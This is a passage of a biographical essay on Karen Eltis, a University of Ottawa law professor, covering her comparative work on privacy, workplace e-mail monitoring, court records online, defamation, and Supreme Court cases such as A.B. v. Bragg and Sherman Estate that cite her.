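# The career and work of Karen Eltis, professor of law at the University of Ottawa

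## Legal training in two traditions and early career, to 2006

Karen Eltis is a full professor in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law. She studies how digital technology affects courts, judges and the people who appear before them, and her university profile lists her specialities as artificial intelligence law and cyberlaw. Her best-known works are *Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age* (2012), a book on what the internet has changed for judges, and the guidelines on artificial intelligence that she co-wrote for Canada's courts in 2024. Much of her writing is comparative law, which compares how different countries answer the same legal problem. She came to this method through an education in three countries and in both of Canada's legal traditions.

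### Two traditions in one country

The common law developed in England, where judges made most of the law of contracts, property and injuries case by case. A common lawyer with a new problem still looks for a similar earlier decision. Civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, starts from a code, a statute that sets out private law (the law between one person and another) in general articles, which judges then apply. Civil law judges read earlier decisions too, but the authority lies in the code. English speakers also use "civil law" to mean all law that is not criminal law.

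Canada has both civil law and common law because France settled Quebec and Britain later took it. In the Quebec Act of 1774, the British Parliament let the colony keep French law for private disputes but applied English law to crimes, a division that remains today. Quebec's current Civil Code dates from the 1990s, while the other provinces and the territories follow the common law. Practising law in Quebec ordinarily requires a civil law degree. The University of Ottawa is in Ontario, just across the river from Quebec, and its law faculty has a section for each tradition.

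Privacy law illustrates the difference. In *Society's Most Vulnerable Under Surveillance*, Eltis (2005) compared the rules. An American who complains of an invasion of privacy has to fit the complaint into one of four torts, a tort being a wrong for which one person can sue another. The tort most likely to cover electronic tracking, intrusion upon seclusion, requires an intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and it rarely succeeds when the person was in public. Four of Canada's common law provinces had passed statutes creating a privacy tort. Eltis found the situation in Quebec "far simpler". Article 3 of the Civil Code gives every person inalienable "personality rights", including respect for name, reputation and privacy. Anyone who violates them is liable under article 1457, the code's general rule on fault, so the claimant can rely on the right itself without fitting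 the complaint into a specific category of wrong.

Eltis's later work depends on two more ideas. The open court principle is the rule that hearings and court records are public unless there is strong reason to restrict them. Judicial independence is the freedom of judges, and of courts as institutions, from control by government or anyone else. In a 1991 judgment that Eltis cites in *The Judicial System in the Digital Age* (2011), Chief Justice Antonio Lamer read "government" broadly, to include any person or body that can pressure judges through authority under the state. This breadth matters for technology because, as Eltis points out, when a government owns a court's servers, people may think the separation of powers has been infringed, even if no official has tried to influence a case.

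### Montreal, Jerusalem and New York

Eltis earned her first degrees at McGill University in Montreal: a Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), a Bachelor of Laws (LLB) and a Bachelor of Arts in political science. The BCL is the academic step towards practice in Quebec, and the LLB was then its equivalent in the common law provinces, so a graduate with both could go on to qualify in either system. In the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Interview with Karen Eltis*, she calls this training "bijuridical/ transystemic". McGill uses the second word for teaching the two traditions together, problem by problem, instead of one after the other.

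She spent 1998–99, the third of her four years of law school, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The two law faculties had no official exchange programme, as she recalls in *Reflections on my time at HU*, but a vice-dean at McGill let her apply anyway, and because she spoke Hebrew she enrolled in the regular law courses. After finishing at McGill she went back to Jerusalem for a Master of Laws (LLM), a postgraduate degree that she completed in a single year, 2000–01. Her subjects were public law and international trade. (The body of her memoir has "LLB" at this point. Her own note of dates at the end has LLM, as does the list of degrees in CIFAR's *Karen Eltis*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.)

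In Jerusalem she also spent a year as a clerk to Aharon Barak, chief justice of the Supreme Court of Israel. A law clerk is a young lawyer who does research and drafting for a judge. Barak presided over the court from 1995 to 2006, and under him it treated Israel's 1992 Basic Law on human dignity and liberty as authority for striking down statutes. The post suited her training, since Israeli law combines an English inheritance with continental influences and the court's judges often consult foreign decisions. Eltis describes it as a comparative clerkship. She told the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that an academic career had never really occurred to her as a student. Encouragement to pursue one came first in Barak's chambers, and also from a McGill professor for whom she had worked as a research assistant. She gives no dates for the clerkship or for two shorter jobs in Israel, at the Attorney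 General's office and the law firm Herzog Fox Ne'eman.

She took a second LLM, this time with a thesis, at Columbia Law School in New York. She was a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an honour for high academic achievement, and earned a certificate in comparative law from Columbia's Parker School. Her profiles don't include the date of the degree, but she must have studied at Columbia after her first stay in Jerusalem, because she mentions that Eyal Benvenisti, one of her teachers at the Hebrew University, taught her again at Columbia.

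According to her published biographies, she then worked in New York as a litigation associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner who works on disputes. The author's note to her 2012 book gives her field as international dispute resolution, which involves parties in different countries who often use private arbitrators instead of national courts. The biographies do not name the firm or state when she worked there. They place her move to the University of Ottawa after New York but do not give the year. She was an associate professor in the Civil Law Section by 2011 and has since become a full professor.

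According to an older University of Ottawa profile, Eltis is fluent in French, English, Hebrew, Spanish and Romanian, and proficient in German and Italian. A comparative lawyer who reads Hebrew and French can work from Israeli and Quebec judgments without waiting for a translation.

### Who may read an employee's e-mail

Eltis dates her interest in technology to her Jerusalem LLM and her work at a law firm, when e-mail was the new technology. Employers were starting to read their employees' e-mail. In *Computer and E-mail Workplace Surveillance in Canada*, Michael Geist (2002), also a law professor at Ottawa, put employee productivity first among the reasons for computer surveillance. His subtitle described a shift from a reasonable expectation of privacy to "reasonable surveillance". He wrote the report for the Canadian Judicial Council, the body of chief justices and associate chief justices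 that oversees federally appointed judges.

American law mostly allowed employers to monitor employees' e-mail. It reasoned that the employer owns the premises and the computer, so an employee who writes on that computer has little reason to expect privacy, and that an employee who can lose the job at any time has in effect accepted the employer's terms by staying. Canadian law was less settled. *Employer Monitoring of Employee*, a 1999 article in the *McGill Law Journal*, called it imprudent to assume that Canadian courts would follow the American cases, because the privacy legislation differed, and argued that employers could monitor only if they did so reasonably. Canadian judges tended to compare e-mail with the telephone and the post, as a professor at the University of Sherbrooke observed in *Le statut juridique du courriel au Canada et aux États-Unis*. This left much undecided, because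 an e-mail sent from work can resemble either a sealed letter, which is private, or a memo on company paper, which is not.

Eltis wrote two articles on the problem. In the first, published in the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal* in 2003, she examined the influence of the emerging American approach on the developing case law of Canada and Israel, and asked in the subtitle, "Should Others Follow Suit?" In the second, published in French in the *McGill Law Journal* in 2006, she asked whether Quebec would "succumb" to the American approach, a verb that strongly suggests she opposed it. In 2011, she summarized her argument by saying that e-mail eavesdropping presents new challenges and that courts and legislators need to address them in light of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights.

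Quebec was a good test because its law gives little support to the property argument. Article 2087 of the Civil Code requires an employer to protect the employee's dignity, and the right to fair and reasonable working conditions in Quebec's own Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms may rule out constant monitoring, as a lawyer explained in National Magazine's *Privacy in the private sector workplace*. Those duties apply whoever owns the computer, so a Quebec judge who adopted the American result would do so without its main premise.

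Judges were monitored at work too. In 2001 US court administrators installed software to monitor the internet use of federal judges and their staff, under a proposed policy that would have required them to waive all expectation of privacy on office equipment. The judges protested, and a milder policy followed that September. In a survey the same year, 29 percent of respondents reported monitoring of e-mail and dial-in use by judges or their staff in Canadian courts, and only half said that anyone had told them it might happen. The Canadian Judicial Council issued guidelines in 2002 that forbid monitoring the content of judges' e-mail, files or legal research under any circumstances. Because someone who reads a judge's correspondence may see a draft judgment, the guidelines protect the secrecy of deliberation and judicial independence as well as privacy. Eltis recounts this history in her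 2011 article, citing both of her e-mail articles.

Later rulings in Israel and Canada support the doubt in her 2003 subtitle, though they are not evidence that the judges had read her. In both countries, ownership still matters but no longer decides the case. Israel's National Labor Court ruled in February 2011 that employers must have a policy on e-mail monitoring and tell employees about it, as IAPP's *Court restricts monitoring of employee e-mail* (2011) reported. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Israeli National Labor Court Severely Restricts Employee Monitoring*, an employer may routinely monitor a business account but may not read a personal message in it without the employee's consent, even if sending the message broke company rules. The employer may not access a personal account without a court order, even if the employee has agreed. The Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *R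 v Cole* (2012) was less detailed. It held that employees have a reasonable expectation of privacy in intimate personal information on a work computer, depending on all the circumstances, and that an employer's right to search the machine does not pass to the police, a point that Mondaq's *Can an employee's Hotmail account be searched for evidence* also notes.

When Eltis (2016) returned to the subject, she divided the burden between employers and employees. Employers should use means that are rationally related to their purpose and minimally intrusive, a standard she took from *R v Oakes*, the 1986 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada set out how a government may justify limiting a Charter right. They should also teach employees what the policy is, so that their consent is meaningful. Employees should label private material and keep it separate. That duty is practical advice, but it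 fits awkwardly with a right that Quebec's code makes inalienable, because a worker who forgets to label a message has not obviously given up that right.

### Surveillance of the sick

In her 2005 article on dementia, Eltis used comparison differently, to ask why North Americans had so readily accepted monitoring of patients that the British Alzheimer's society had stopped to question. In the United States and Canada, Alzheimer's societies and police ran programmes called "Safe Return" and "Safely Home". A patient prone to wandering wore a bracelet, and the police kept personal details in a database so that they could bring the patient home. The programmes did not yet use GPS, but some families and carers had begun to fit patients with locators that did. The British society had suspended the introduction of such monitoring until it had explored the ethics. Legal tradition cannot be the whole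 answer, since Britain, the United States and most of Canada share the common law. Eltis looked instead to what she called the "culture of care", each country's attitudes to looking after the old.

She also argued that existing law could do almost nothing about the problem. Constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state, but here relatives and nurses are doing the watching. Anti-stalking laws require the watcher to act with malice and the person watched to feel fear. A private lawsuit needs someone to bring it, and the person with legal authority to sue for the patient is usually the one who attached the device. The same obstacle exists in Quebec, even though the right to privacy is clearly written into law there. She thought these gaps reflected a habit of automatically putting an old person's health ahead of "abstract" interests such as dignity.

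Eltis wanted doctors, ethicists and lawyers to work out principles for legislation, with tracking as a regulated last resort. She accepted the programmes' merits and did not ask for an end to them or a ban on GPS. She warned that tracking might become the expected standard of care, so that a family or nursing home that declined it would risk liability and a patient who refused it in advance might lose insurance cover. She presented this as the logical end of the trend but cited no case of it. The article also found readers outside law. Bartlett (2015), in *Realising disability rights in dementia care*, quoted her on the human rights concerns that GPS raises while describing the medical profession's disagreement about it.

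Soon afterwards she turned to genetic testing. Lawyers had mostly worried about insurers and employers using a result against the person tested. In *Genetic Determinism and Discrimination* (2007), Eltis examined the stigma that a whole group can face when researchers associate a mutation with it, including members who were never tested or asked for their consent. She cited a survey on testing for the BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 13 percent of the Jewish women questioned feared that testing would lead to more antisemitism.

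## Judicial education and the first book on courts and the internet, 2007 to 2012

Around 2007 Eltis became a senior adviser to the National Judicial Institute, which provides continuing education for Canada's judges. She estimated that date in *Digitalizing our courts*, a CBA National Magazine podcast interview from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. She recalled that people at the institute were already discussing how to bring courts into the digital age and what judicial ethics would then require. She had left the post by 2011. She has also worked with the International Organization for Judicial Training and with judicial colleges abroad, including the one in Victoria, Australia.

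Eltis told CBA National Magazine that judges and lawyers need to understand how technology affects their professional duties, but do not need to master it because others can do that for them. She attributed most of the embarrassing slips to inattention, which training can correct. She also addressed the judiciary in her academic work, writing a 2009 paper with Fabien Gélinas on judicial independence and the appointment of judges, and publishing a survey in 2010 of what new technologies meant for judicial ethics.

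She also returned to Columbia Law School, where she had taken her second LLM. She was a visiting scholar there by 2011 and taught "Comparative Constitutional Rights in the Digital Age". According to CIFAR, Columbia gave the course an "Innovative Course Designation" in 2012.

### What paper used to protect

Her main work of these years is the 2011 article "The Judicial System in the Digital Age", published in the *McGill Law Journal*. It starts from the difficulty of getting access to paper court files. The files have long been public, but a person who wanted to read about a neighbour's lawsuit had to know that it existed, go to the right courthouse and ask a clerk for the file, so few people did. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, a phrase from a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court denied journalists access to a man's FBI criminal record. Court files lose this protection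 when they are posted online, even if the rule about what is public stays the same.

Unlike a clerk, a search engine also gathers scraps about a person from unrelated pages, some of them false or about somebody else, and the result looks like a profile of that person. Eltis thought judges were as exposed to this as litigants. Her example is Lady Cosgrove, the first woman to sit in Scotland's highest courts. After Lady Cosgrove ruled in the case of Fatima Helow, a Palestinian asylum seeker, Helow's lawyers looked the judge up on Google and found that she belonged to the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. They challenged her impartiality on that ground, without claiming that the decision itself showed any bias. The Scottish court rejected the challenge in 2007, and the House of Lords agreed in 2008.

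Eltis read the episode as a warning that web searches would bring more frivolous accusations, and that minority judges would suffer most. The danger is real, but the case is weak evidence for it, because the information was accurate and already public, and the courts dealt with the complaint in the ordinary way. A rule that judges must step aside when they have a real connection to one party is also of little use unless the parties can find out about that connection.

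### How the court loses its own documents

In Canadian law, a court has a "supervisory and protecting power over its own records", as the Supreme Court put it in 1982. Eltis argued that online posting destroys this power in practice, because a court can correct the copy on its own site but cannot recall copies other people have made.

She illustrated this with a suit in Tel Aviv. A man who kept his sexual orientation secret sued a gay dating site that had refused to delete some postings. He alleged that a former lover had taken over his pseudonym on the site, revealed his identity and spread falsehoods about his HIV status. The court system automatically posted all pleadings online, including his, and so published the details he was suing to suppress. The judge agreed to his lawyer's request to remove them, but the first version was already circulating. Eltis partly blamed the lawyer, who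 had realized too late that the statement of claim would go online.

A business can suffer in the same way. While contesting a merger involving the grocery chain Whole Foods, the US Federal Trade Commission electronically filed improperly redacted memoranda that disclosed the company's plans to close some stores.

Eltis then turned to how this loss of control affects people who have not yet come to court. A man she calls "Stewart", arrested for drug trafficking in New Mexico, agreed to testify against his co-defendants. Prosecutors filed his plea agreement, which became available on PACER, the online system through which the public can download American federal court files. The document then appeared on whosarat.com, a website that claimed to have exposed more than 4,300 cooperating witnesses and undercover agents. His co-defendants pasted the site's material on utility poles and car windshields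 in his neighbourhood and mailed it to residents. They might well have learned of the deal anyway, since he was going to testify against them, and Eltis conceded that people could reach witnesses before the internet. But she argued that online posting makes intimidation far easier, and in this case it gave the co-defendants an official document to show his neighbours.

She reasoned that witnesses who expect such treatment will refuse to testify, and people with good claims will not sue. Unrestricted posting, which courts adopted in the name of access, can therefore keep people out of court. In 2004 Peter Winn, an American lawyer whom she quotes, had called this the greatest danger of all. Eltis went further, treating privacy as an "ally" of access to justice, so that a judge who hides a litigant's name also helps keep the courts open to future litigants.

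That step matters because of the test Canadian judges apply. Under two Supreme Court cases, *Dagenais* (1994) and *Mentuck* (2001), a judge may restrict publicity only if doing so would prevent a serious risk to the proper administration of justice, no reasonable alternative would work, and the benefits outweigh the harm to other rights, including free expression. A litigant who pleads embarrassment will usually fail, but if exposure stops people from suing at all, it threatens the administration of justice, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent.

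### Privacy that belongs to the person

Eltis did not think better redaction software would be enough, because Canadian judges already had the power to protect litigants and were reluctant to use it. In a 2007 Quebec case, a woman sued a former partner who, she said, had hidden his sexually transmitted disease and infected her. The court refused her request to remove the details that identified her because hers was an ordinary civil claim, not a family matter. Several legal databases voluntarily removed her name because the facts were so intimate. In 1992, another Quebec court had refused to let a haemophiliac with HIV sue the Red Cross under a pseudonym, reasoning that secrecy would endorse a backward attitude to the disease.

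She traced this reluctance to the common law's idea of privacy, which grew out of property. English judges protected the home ("the house of every one is his castle", in a case of 1604) and later private letters, which they treated as property. Americans turned this into a right to be left alone. In the modern version, a person has as much privacy as society thinks it reasonable to expect. Eltis objected that a court file is not a place into which anyone can withdraw, and that people expect less privacy as they get used to intrusion, so the law protects less of it the more often others invade it.

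In Eltis's view, the personality rights of the civil law avoid both problems. Civil lawyers distinguish what a person is (*être*) from what a person has (*avoir*), and they place privacy in the first category, as part of human dignity. On this view, a woman's medical history is still hers after it enters a public file. Eltis argued that judges who thought of privacy this way would stop seeing orders that protect litigants as sacrifices of openness.

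The comparison is attractive, but her own examples weaken it. Both the infected woman and the haemophiliac lost in Quebec, where the personality rights in the current code had been in force for more than a decade by 2007. This may be because the open court principle is public law, which Quebec took from England, so its judges set the code aside when they decide who may read a file. If so, a better theory of privacy would not have been enough to help either plaintiff. Practice also varied among Europe's civil law countries. Eltis reported that France and Belgium had begun to anonymize the judgments they put online, but Switzerland had not yet done so. A short delay between filing and posting would be a simpler remedy than a new concept of privacy. In the Tel Aviv case, a few days would have given the man's lawyer time to ask for anonymity.

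The word "access" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a litigant's access to a court or the public's access to what the court does. Privacy helps the litigant, but it still conflicts with access for a reporter or researcher who wants the file. Eltis showed that privacy deserves more weight than judges had assumed, because future litigants also have an interest in it, but her argument doesn't remove the need to balance privacy against public access.

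It is hard to tell from her evidence how much more this weighs, because everyone in her examples went to court. People who never sue leave no court file, so evidence about them would have to come from surveys or from lawyers who advised them.

The opposing argument, for full openness, is an old one. In its 1982 judgment, the Supreme Court quoted the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "Where there is no publicity there is no justice." Publicity keeps a check on the judge, but that check was weak when court files were only on paper. Someone who suspects that a court treats one kind of defendant too gently has to read hundreds of files, which is practical only if they are online. Names can matter too, for instance to a tenant who wants to know how often a landlord has been sued. Practical obscurity mostly hindered people who, unlike newspapers and large companies, had no staff to send to the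 courthouse.

Eltis accepted that open courts come first. She mostly asked for identifying details to be removed, which leaves the evidence and the judge's reasoning open to anybody. Bentham's argument has little force against that proposal, but it has more against her suggestion that transparency should depend on the quality and accuracy of information instead of its quantity. Somebody would have to decide which parts of a file are good enough for the public to see, and if the court decided, it would be choosing the evidence used to scrutinize it.

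### *Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age*

Irwin Law, a Toronto publisher, released the book in 2012. It is short, with seven chapters in 135 pages. The first chapter introduces the issues, including the use of technology to measure how judges spend their working time. The second is about judges who do their own research on the internet. A common law judgment has to give reasons that later readers can check, but a web page can change or vanish after a judge cites it, a problem librarians call link rot. Wikipedia poses a further problem because anyone may have written the sentence the judge relied on.

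Chapter 3 returns to litigants' privacy and electronic records. Chapter 4 covers anonymization and how it fails. Eltis had already pointed out in her article that in a small town, the circumstances of a case can identify someone whose name the court has removed. Two chapters are about curiosity directed at judges, one on people who search for them online and one on Facebook, subtitled "For Judges Less Is More". The last chapter covers jurors who look up the case they are hearing or post about it. The University of Ottawa's notice of the book also lists judicial appointments and the diversity of the bench among its subjects.

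Eltis wanted judges to adopt an attitude of "cautious openness". She recommended that they keep paper copies of any web source they use and be very careful with Wikipedia. She also recommended that they treat protecting litigants' privacy as a positive duty, even when no one has asked them to, and not rush to put their decisions online. As an appendix, she reprinted a 2009 memorandum giving the chief judges of the United States courts guidance on internet material in judicial opinions.

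The *McGill Law Journal* published a nineteen-page review of the book. In the review, *Eyes on the Horizon*, Christina Spiesel (2013) called the book "thoughtful, nuanced, and broadly informed". Spiesel is a research scholar at Yale Law School who writes about images and digital culture in the law and has no legal training. She was surprised to find a professional law book moving, and attributed this to Eltis's evident love for the culture of law. She agreed with Eltis's main demand, that courts should think about technology in advance instead of reacting to it.

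She also thought the advice on paper copies incomplete, because the copies preserve the source for the judge but someone who reads the decision years later may have no way to see them. (A court could solve this by putting the copy in the public file.) In her account, no rule removes the dilemma that social media create for judges, who lose touch with the people in the courtroom if they stay away and risk no longer appearing neutral if they join. In a 2012 American survey that she cites, 46.1 percent of the judges who responded already used social networking sites.

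Spiesel's first reservation was that the book deals with text and does not examine multimedia or the flood of pictures into legal argument. She disclosed an interest in the point, as she had co-authored a book on that subject. The omission was reasonable in a short book for busy judges, but it left them with little help on photographs and video as evidence. Spiesel also noted that the introduction mentions court servers but the book does not discuss them further. She thought they were central to judicial independence, because anyone who can get into a court's network may learn which way a judge is leaning before the decision comes out.

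Spiesel's other doubt concerned Eltis's theory, a proposed hybrid of the common law and civil law ideas of privacy. She warned that this might be very difficult to achieve, at least in the United States, where companies make money by collecting and circulating personal information. The objection is strong against a general reform of privacy law, which those companies would resist, but weaker against the narrower proposal about court files, since a court can decide what it posts without any company's consent.

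Spiesel ended with a story that complicates the idea that litigants fear exposure. In 2011 two boys in Kentucky sexually assaulted an unconscious teenage girl and showed photographs of her to classmates. The juvenile court sealed the file, which protected the boys. The girl thought their plea agreement was too lenient and named them on Twitter. When a defence lawyer demanded that she be charged with contempt of court, she started an online petition that drew fifty thousand signatures. The judge then opened the records. Practical obscurity would not have helped her, because she wanted to decide for herself who heard the story. A right that belongs to the person fits that wish better than a right to be left alone, although the boys could have claimed the same right.

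### *A.B. v. Bragg*

During that dispute, another teenager was waiting for a ruling from the Supreme Court of Canada. In March 2010 a 15-year-old girl in Nova Scotia found a fake Facebook profile with her photograph, a slightly altered version of her name, unkind remarks about her looks and sexually explicit references. Facebook supplied the profile's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and her lawyer traced it to Eastlink, a provider owned by Bragg Communications. Eastlink was willing to identify the user if a court authorized it, so the girl applied through her father for an order that would allow her to sue for defamation. She asked to be identified by initials and to have publication of the profile's contents banned, but did not ask for a closed hearing.

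Eastlink did not object, but the *Halifax Herald* and Global Television opposed both the anonymity and the ban. The judge ordered Eastlink to disclose the name but refused her other requests because she had given no evidence of specific harm to her. He also suspended the disclosure until she either won anonymity on appeal or filed under her real name. Unless she won the appeal, she could learn who had humiliated her only by publicly identifying herself as the subject of the profile. The Court of Appeal agreed with him, and both courts ordered her to pay the media companies' costs.

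The Supreme Court of Canada reversed most of this in September 2012. In *A.B. v. Bragg Communications Inc. et al* (2012), Justice Rosalie Abella wrote for all seven judges that a court can find "objectively discernable harm" by reason and logic, without proof that a particular child is fragile. The law presumes that children are vulnerable because of their age. She weighed this against the harm to the press of not knowing the girl's name, which the court had already called minimal in a 1988 case about complainants in sexual assault trials. The girl could therefore proceed as A.B. Once she was anonymous, the parts of the profile that did not identify her could not hurt her, so the court refused the wider ban. It also cancelled the costs orders. The Canadian Media Lawyers Association's *A.B. v Bragg Communications Inc* (2012) describes the finding of harm as "based solely on her age and the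 general harms of cyberbullying".

The court cited Eltis once, for her 2011 article rather than the book. In paragraph 14 of the judgment, which lawweb.in's *Appeal allowed for disclosing the identity of a person* (2012) reprints in full, Abella wrote that the case concerned not merely the girl's privacy but her privacy from the "relentlessly intrusive humiliation of sexualized online bullying". She cited page 302 of Eltis's article in support, along with an article on pseudonyms by Carole Lucock and Michael Yeo.

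Eltis mentions embarrassment and the bullying of witnesses on page 301, but on page 302 she argues that indiscriminate posting deters people from going to court. Ten paragraphs later, the court accepted a version of this argument, which is her central claim. Abella reasoned that a bullied child who cannot be anonymous may take no legal action, and that this harms both children and the administration of justice. For this point she relied on a Nova Scotia task force on cyberbullying rather than on Eltis, and also cited Winn's 2004 article at the page from which Eltis had quoted his warning.

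How the article reached the judges is unknown. CIPPIC, an internet policy clinic at Eltis's university, intervened in the case to argue for more anonymity, and its web page on the appeal, *A.B. v. Bragg Communications, 2012 SCC 46, (Anonymity in Judicial Proceedings)*, lists the article among the resources.

Eltis later told CBA National Magazine that in *Bragg* the court had recognized that the question in the digital age is "not just about privacy" but about access. That is a fair account of Abella's reasoning, but the court kept the traditional balancing test, which Eltis had called artificial when judges leave its terms undefined, and did not mention personality rights. The court also based much of its decision on the girl's age. An adult such as the Quebec plaintiff of 2007 could ask a judge to infer harm from reason and logic, but could not rely on the vulnerability that the law presumes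 in a child.

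## Princeton, Supreme Court citations and private platforms, 2013 to 2023

In the decade after *Bragg*, Eltis extended her use of the civil law idea of privacy from court files to defamation law. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada relied on human dignity, the value behind that idea, when it restated the test for closing a court file. Eltis also grew more concerned about the companies whose software courts depended on.

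### Ottawa, Princeton and a second edition

Irwin Law, her publisher, lists Eltis as a former co-director of the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society and as director of its Human Rights Research and Education Centre. Her profiles give no dates for either post, but her directorship had probably ended by about 2014. John Packer signed the human rights centre's *Annual Report 2016* (2022) as director, and the director's message in the *2019 Annual Report* (2022) mentions renewal for a second five-year term.

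From 2016 to 2018 Eltis was an affiliate of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. One Ottawa profile describes this as a research fellowship, but she wrote "Affiliate" in an author's note from that time. Her link with the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center in Jerusalem seems to have been looser. The Hebrew University's cyber law programme, which is part of the centre, has a profile of her and links to two of her blog posts but lists no position for her there. One post concerns *Google v. Equustek* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order against Google that applied outside Canada.

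The second edition of *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* came out in June 2016. Eltis kept the main subjects of the first and added cyber intimidation, free speech online, litigant anonymity and the "right to be forgotten", a person's claim to have old information removed from search results. She later described a European who sued Google to hide an embarrassing detail of his finances and won, though the case made the detail known worldwide. The book was a finalist for the Walter Owen Book Prize in 2017.

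Judges can also face online intimidation, and by custom they answer critics only in their judgments. Eltis had advised judges in 2012 that "less is more" on Facebook. "Revisiting the Limits on Judicial Expression in the Digital Age", which she and Y. Mersel published in the *National Journal of Constitutional Law* in 2018, called in its subtitle for proportionality where judges face cyber intimidation. She had applied the same standard to employers who read e-mail. Under it, a restriction should serve a real purpose and go no further than necessary. This would leave most of the customary restraint on judges in place, since a judge who argues about a pending case online looks partial. A rule against answering threats or an organized campaign of lies is harder to defend, although a chief justice could often reply with less risk than the judge under attack.

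### When telling the truth is unreasonable

The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, commissioned papers from several academics when it began reviewing the law of defamation, which covers publications that damage a person's reputation. Kleefeld (2017), in *Defamation Law in the Internet Age*, listed Eltis's paper among the first four. Her paper grew into an article for the *McGill Law Journal*, which CIFAR dates to 2019.

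In common-law defamation, a defendant who proves a statement true wins. Eltis (2017), in *Is “Truthtelling” Decontextualized Online Still Reasonable?*, argued that this rule works poorly online. A search engine can show a true fact about someone without the circumstances that explain it, which may do as much damage as a lie. She thought the rule could also be unfair to defendants, who may have had good reason to say something they cannot prove.

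Quebec has no separate wrong of defamation. The claimant relies on the Civil Code's general rule on fault and must prove fault, injury and a causal link between them. In *Prud'homme* (2002), the Supreme Court described three ways of being at fault: saying something unpleasant while knowing it is false, saying something unpleasant that a reasonable person would have doubted, and saying something unpleasant but true "without any valid reason for doing so". Eltis illustrates the third with someone who announces a colleague's extramarital affair on a social network. She wanted Ontario to adopt this approach, so that the plaintiff would have to show that the statement was unreasonable in its context. Truth and public interest would be factors in that assessment, but neither would be decisive.

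Her main evidence that a common law court could reason this way is *Whatcott v. Canadian Broadcasting Corp.* (2015), a Saskatchewan case. Whatcott had distributed a flyer containing the phrase "kill the homosexual", with a disclaimer on its second page. The broadcaster showed the phrase for no more than five seconds and left out the disclaimer. The judge found that viewers would think Whatcott favoured violence, which misrepresented his views, and held the broadcast defamatory even though the words shown were his. The province's Court of Appeal upheld that finding and reversed only the damages for malice. Eltis thought the trial judge had applied a civil law method without knowing it.

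The case doesn't fully support her argument. Common law judges have always asked what a publication would mean to an ordinary reader or viewer, and a misleading selection of true words can carry a false meaning. Whatcott won because viewers came away believing something untrue. Nobody who reads about the colleague's affair is misled, so the common law gives no remedy in defamation, and this is the real difference from Quebec. A separate claim for publishing private facts, which Ontario judges were starting to recognize, might protect the colleague without any change to defamation law.

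The common law was also less rigid than her contrast implies. She quoted a 2004 article for the rule that a reasonable mistake is no excuse, but in 2009 the Supreme Court of Canada created a defence for people who publish on matters of public interest and take proper care to check the facts, even if what they publish turns out to be wrong.

Free speech is the harder problem. Eltis argued that her approach would restrict expression less, because the plaintiff would carry the burden of proof. But she also wrote that in most circumstances a reasonable person would not spread even true information online if it was likely to harm someone's reputation. Under the common law, a former waitress who posts an accurate account of how a restaurant treated its staff is safe if she has the documents to prove it. Eltis's test would require her to persuade a judge that she had reason enough to speak, and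 she could not be sure of succeeding when she posted. Robert Danay, whom Eltis cites for his criticism of the common law, had complained that Canadian judges favoured plaintiffs because they treated the internet as "uniformly menacing", and the same complaint could be made about a presumption against posting harmful truths.

Eltis wanted website operators to carry some responsibility as well. In *Corriveau c. Canoe inc.* (2010), a Quebec court held a news site liable for insults that readers posted about a lawyer on a blog it hosted. The site had reserved the right to control content, so the judge expected it to take reasonable steps to remove the insults. Eltis added that such duties might need outside oversight, but did not pursue the question.

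She has also become a co-editor of *Defamation Law: Canada, UK, Australia, United States*, a treatise that now covers deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings of real people). According to CIFAR, the treatise has been cited in more than 400 Canadian cases, though that figure is for the whole work and doesn't measure her contribution.

### Three more Supreme Court cases

CIFAR lists three Supreme Court judgments after *Bragg* that cited her work. They are very unequal evidence of her influence.

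The first was about where to sue. In 2011 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* accused a Canadian businessman named Goldhar of penny-pinching in managing an Israeli football club, and he sued in Ontario. Holcroft-Emmess (2018) recounts in *Haaretz.com v Goldhar* that most readers were in Israel, but at least 200 people had read the article online in Canada. The court voted six to three to stop the Ontario case because Israel was clearly the better place for it. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Haaretz.com v. Goldhar* (2018), the existing rules were flexible enough to deal with online defamation. Eltis had worried that Canadian courts would lose the power to remedy harm felt in Canada, but she welcomed the judges' attention to context.

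CIFAR labels this citation "collective report", which probably refers to the Law Commission of Ontario's defamation project. The commission says the judgment cited the project, which had published a consultation paper, *Defamation in the Internet Age* (2017), seven months earlier. If the label does refer to the project, Eltis shares the citation with everyone who contributed to it, and the citation does not show that the judges considered her own argument about truth.

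In *Quebec (Attorney General) v. 9147-0732 Québec inc.* (2020), a company fined for doing construction work without a licence argued that the minimum fine was cruel and unusual punishment under the Charter. The court held that this protection applies only to human beings. Although the case had no obvious connection with the internet, the University of Ottawa and CIFAR both list it among those that cited Eltis's research on privacy. Neither names the work cited or the point it supported. The most likely link is human dignity, which the judges treated as the purpose of the protection.

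The citations in the third case are much easier to assess. Bernard and Honey Sherman, a prominent Toronto couple, were found dead at home in December 2017, and police investigated their deaths as homicides. The trustees of their estates asked a court to seal the probate files, which would show who was to inherit. A judge sealed them for two years. The *Toronto Star* and its journalist Kevin Donovan challenged the orders, and the Court of Appeal lifted them, partly because it regarded the family's privacy as a purely personal concern.

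In *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada also refused to seal the files, but Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for all seven judges, disagreed with the Court of Appeal about privacy. Anyone who wants to restrict an open court must show a serious risk to an important public interest, and Kasirer held that privacy can be such an interest when it protects a person's dignity, meaning the ability to control how one presents the core aspects of oneself to others. The risk is serious only if the file would reveal something from a person's "biographical core". The names and addresses of heirs are not part of that core, even when the heirs are connected with an unsolved murder.

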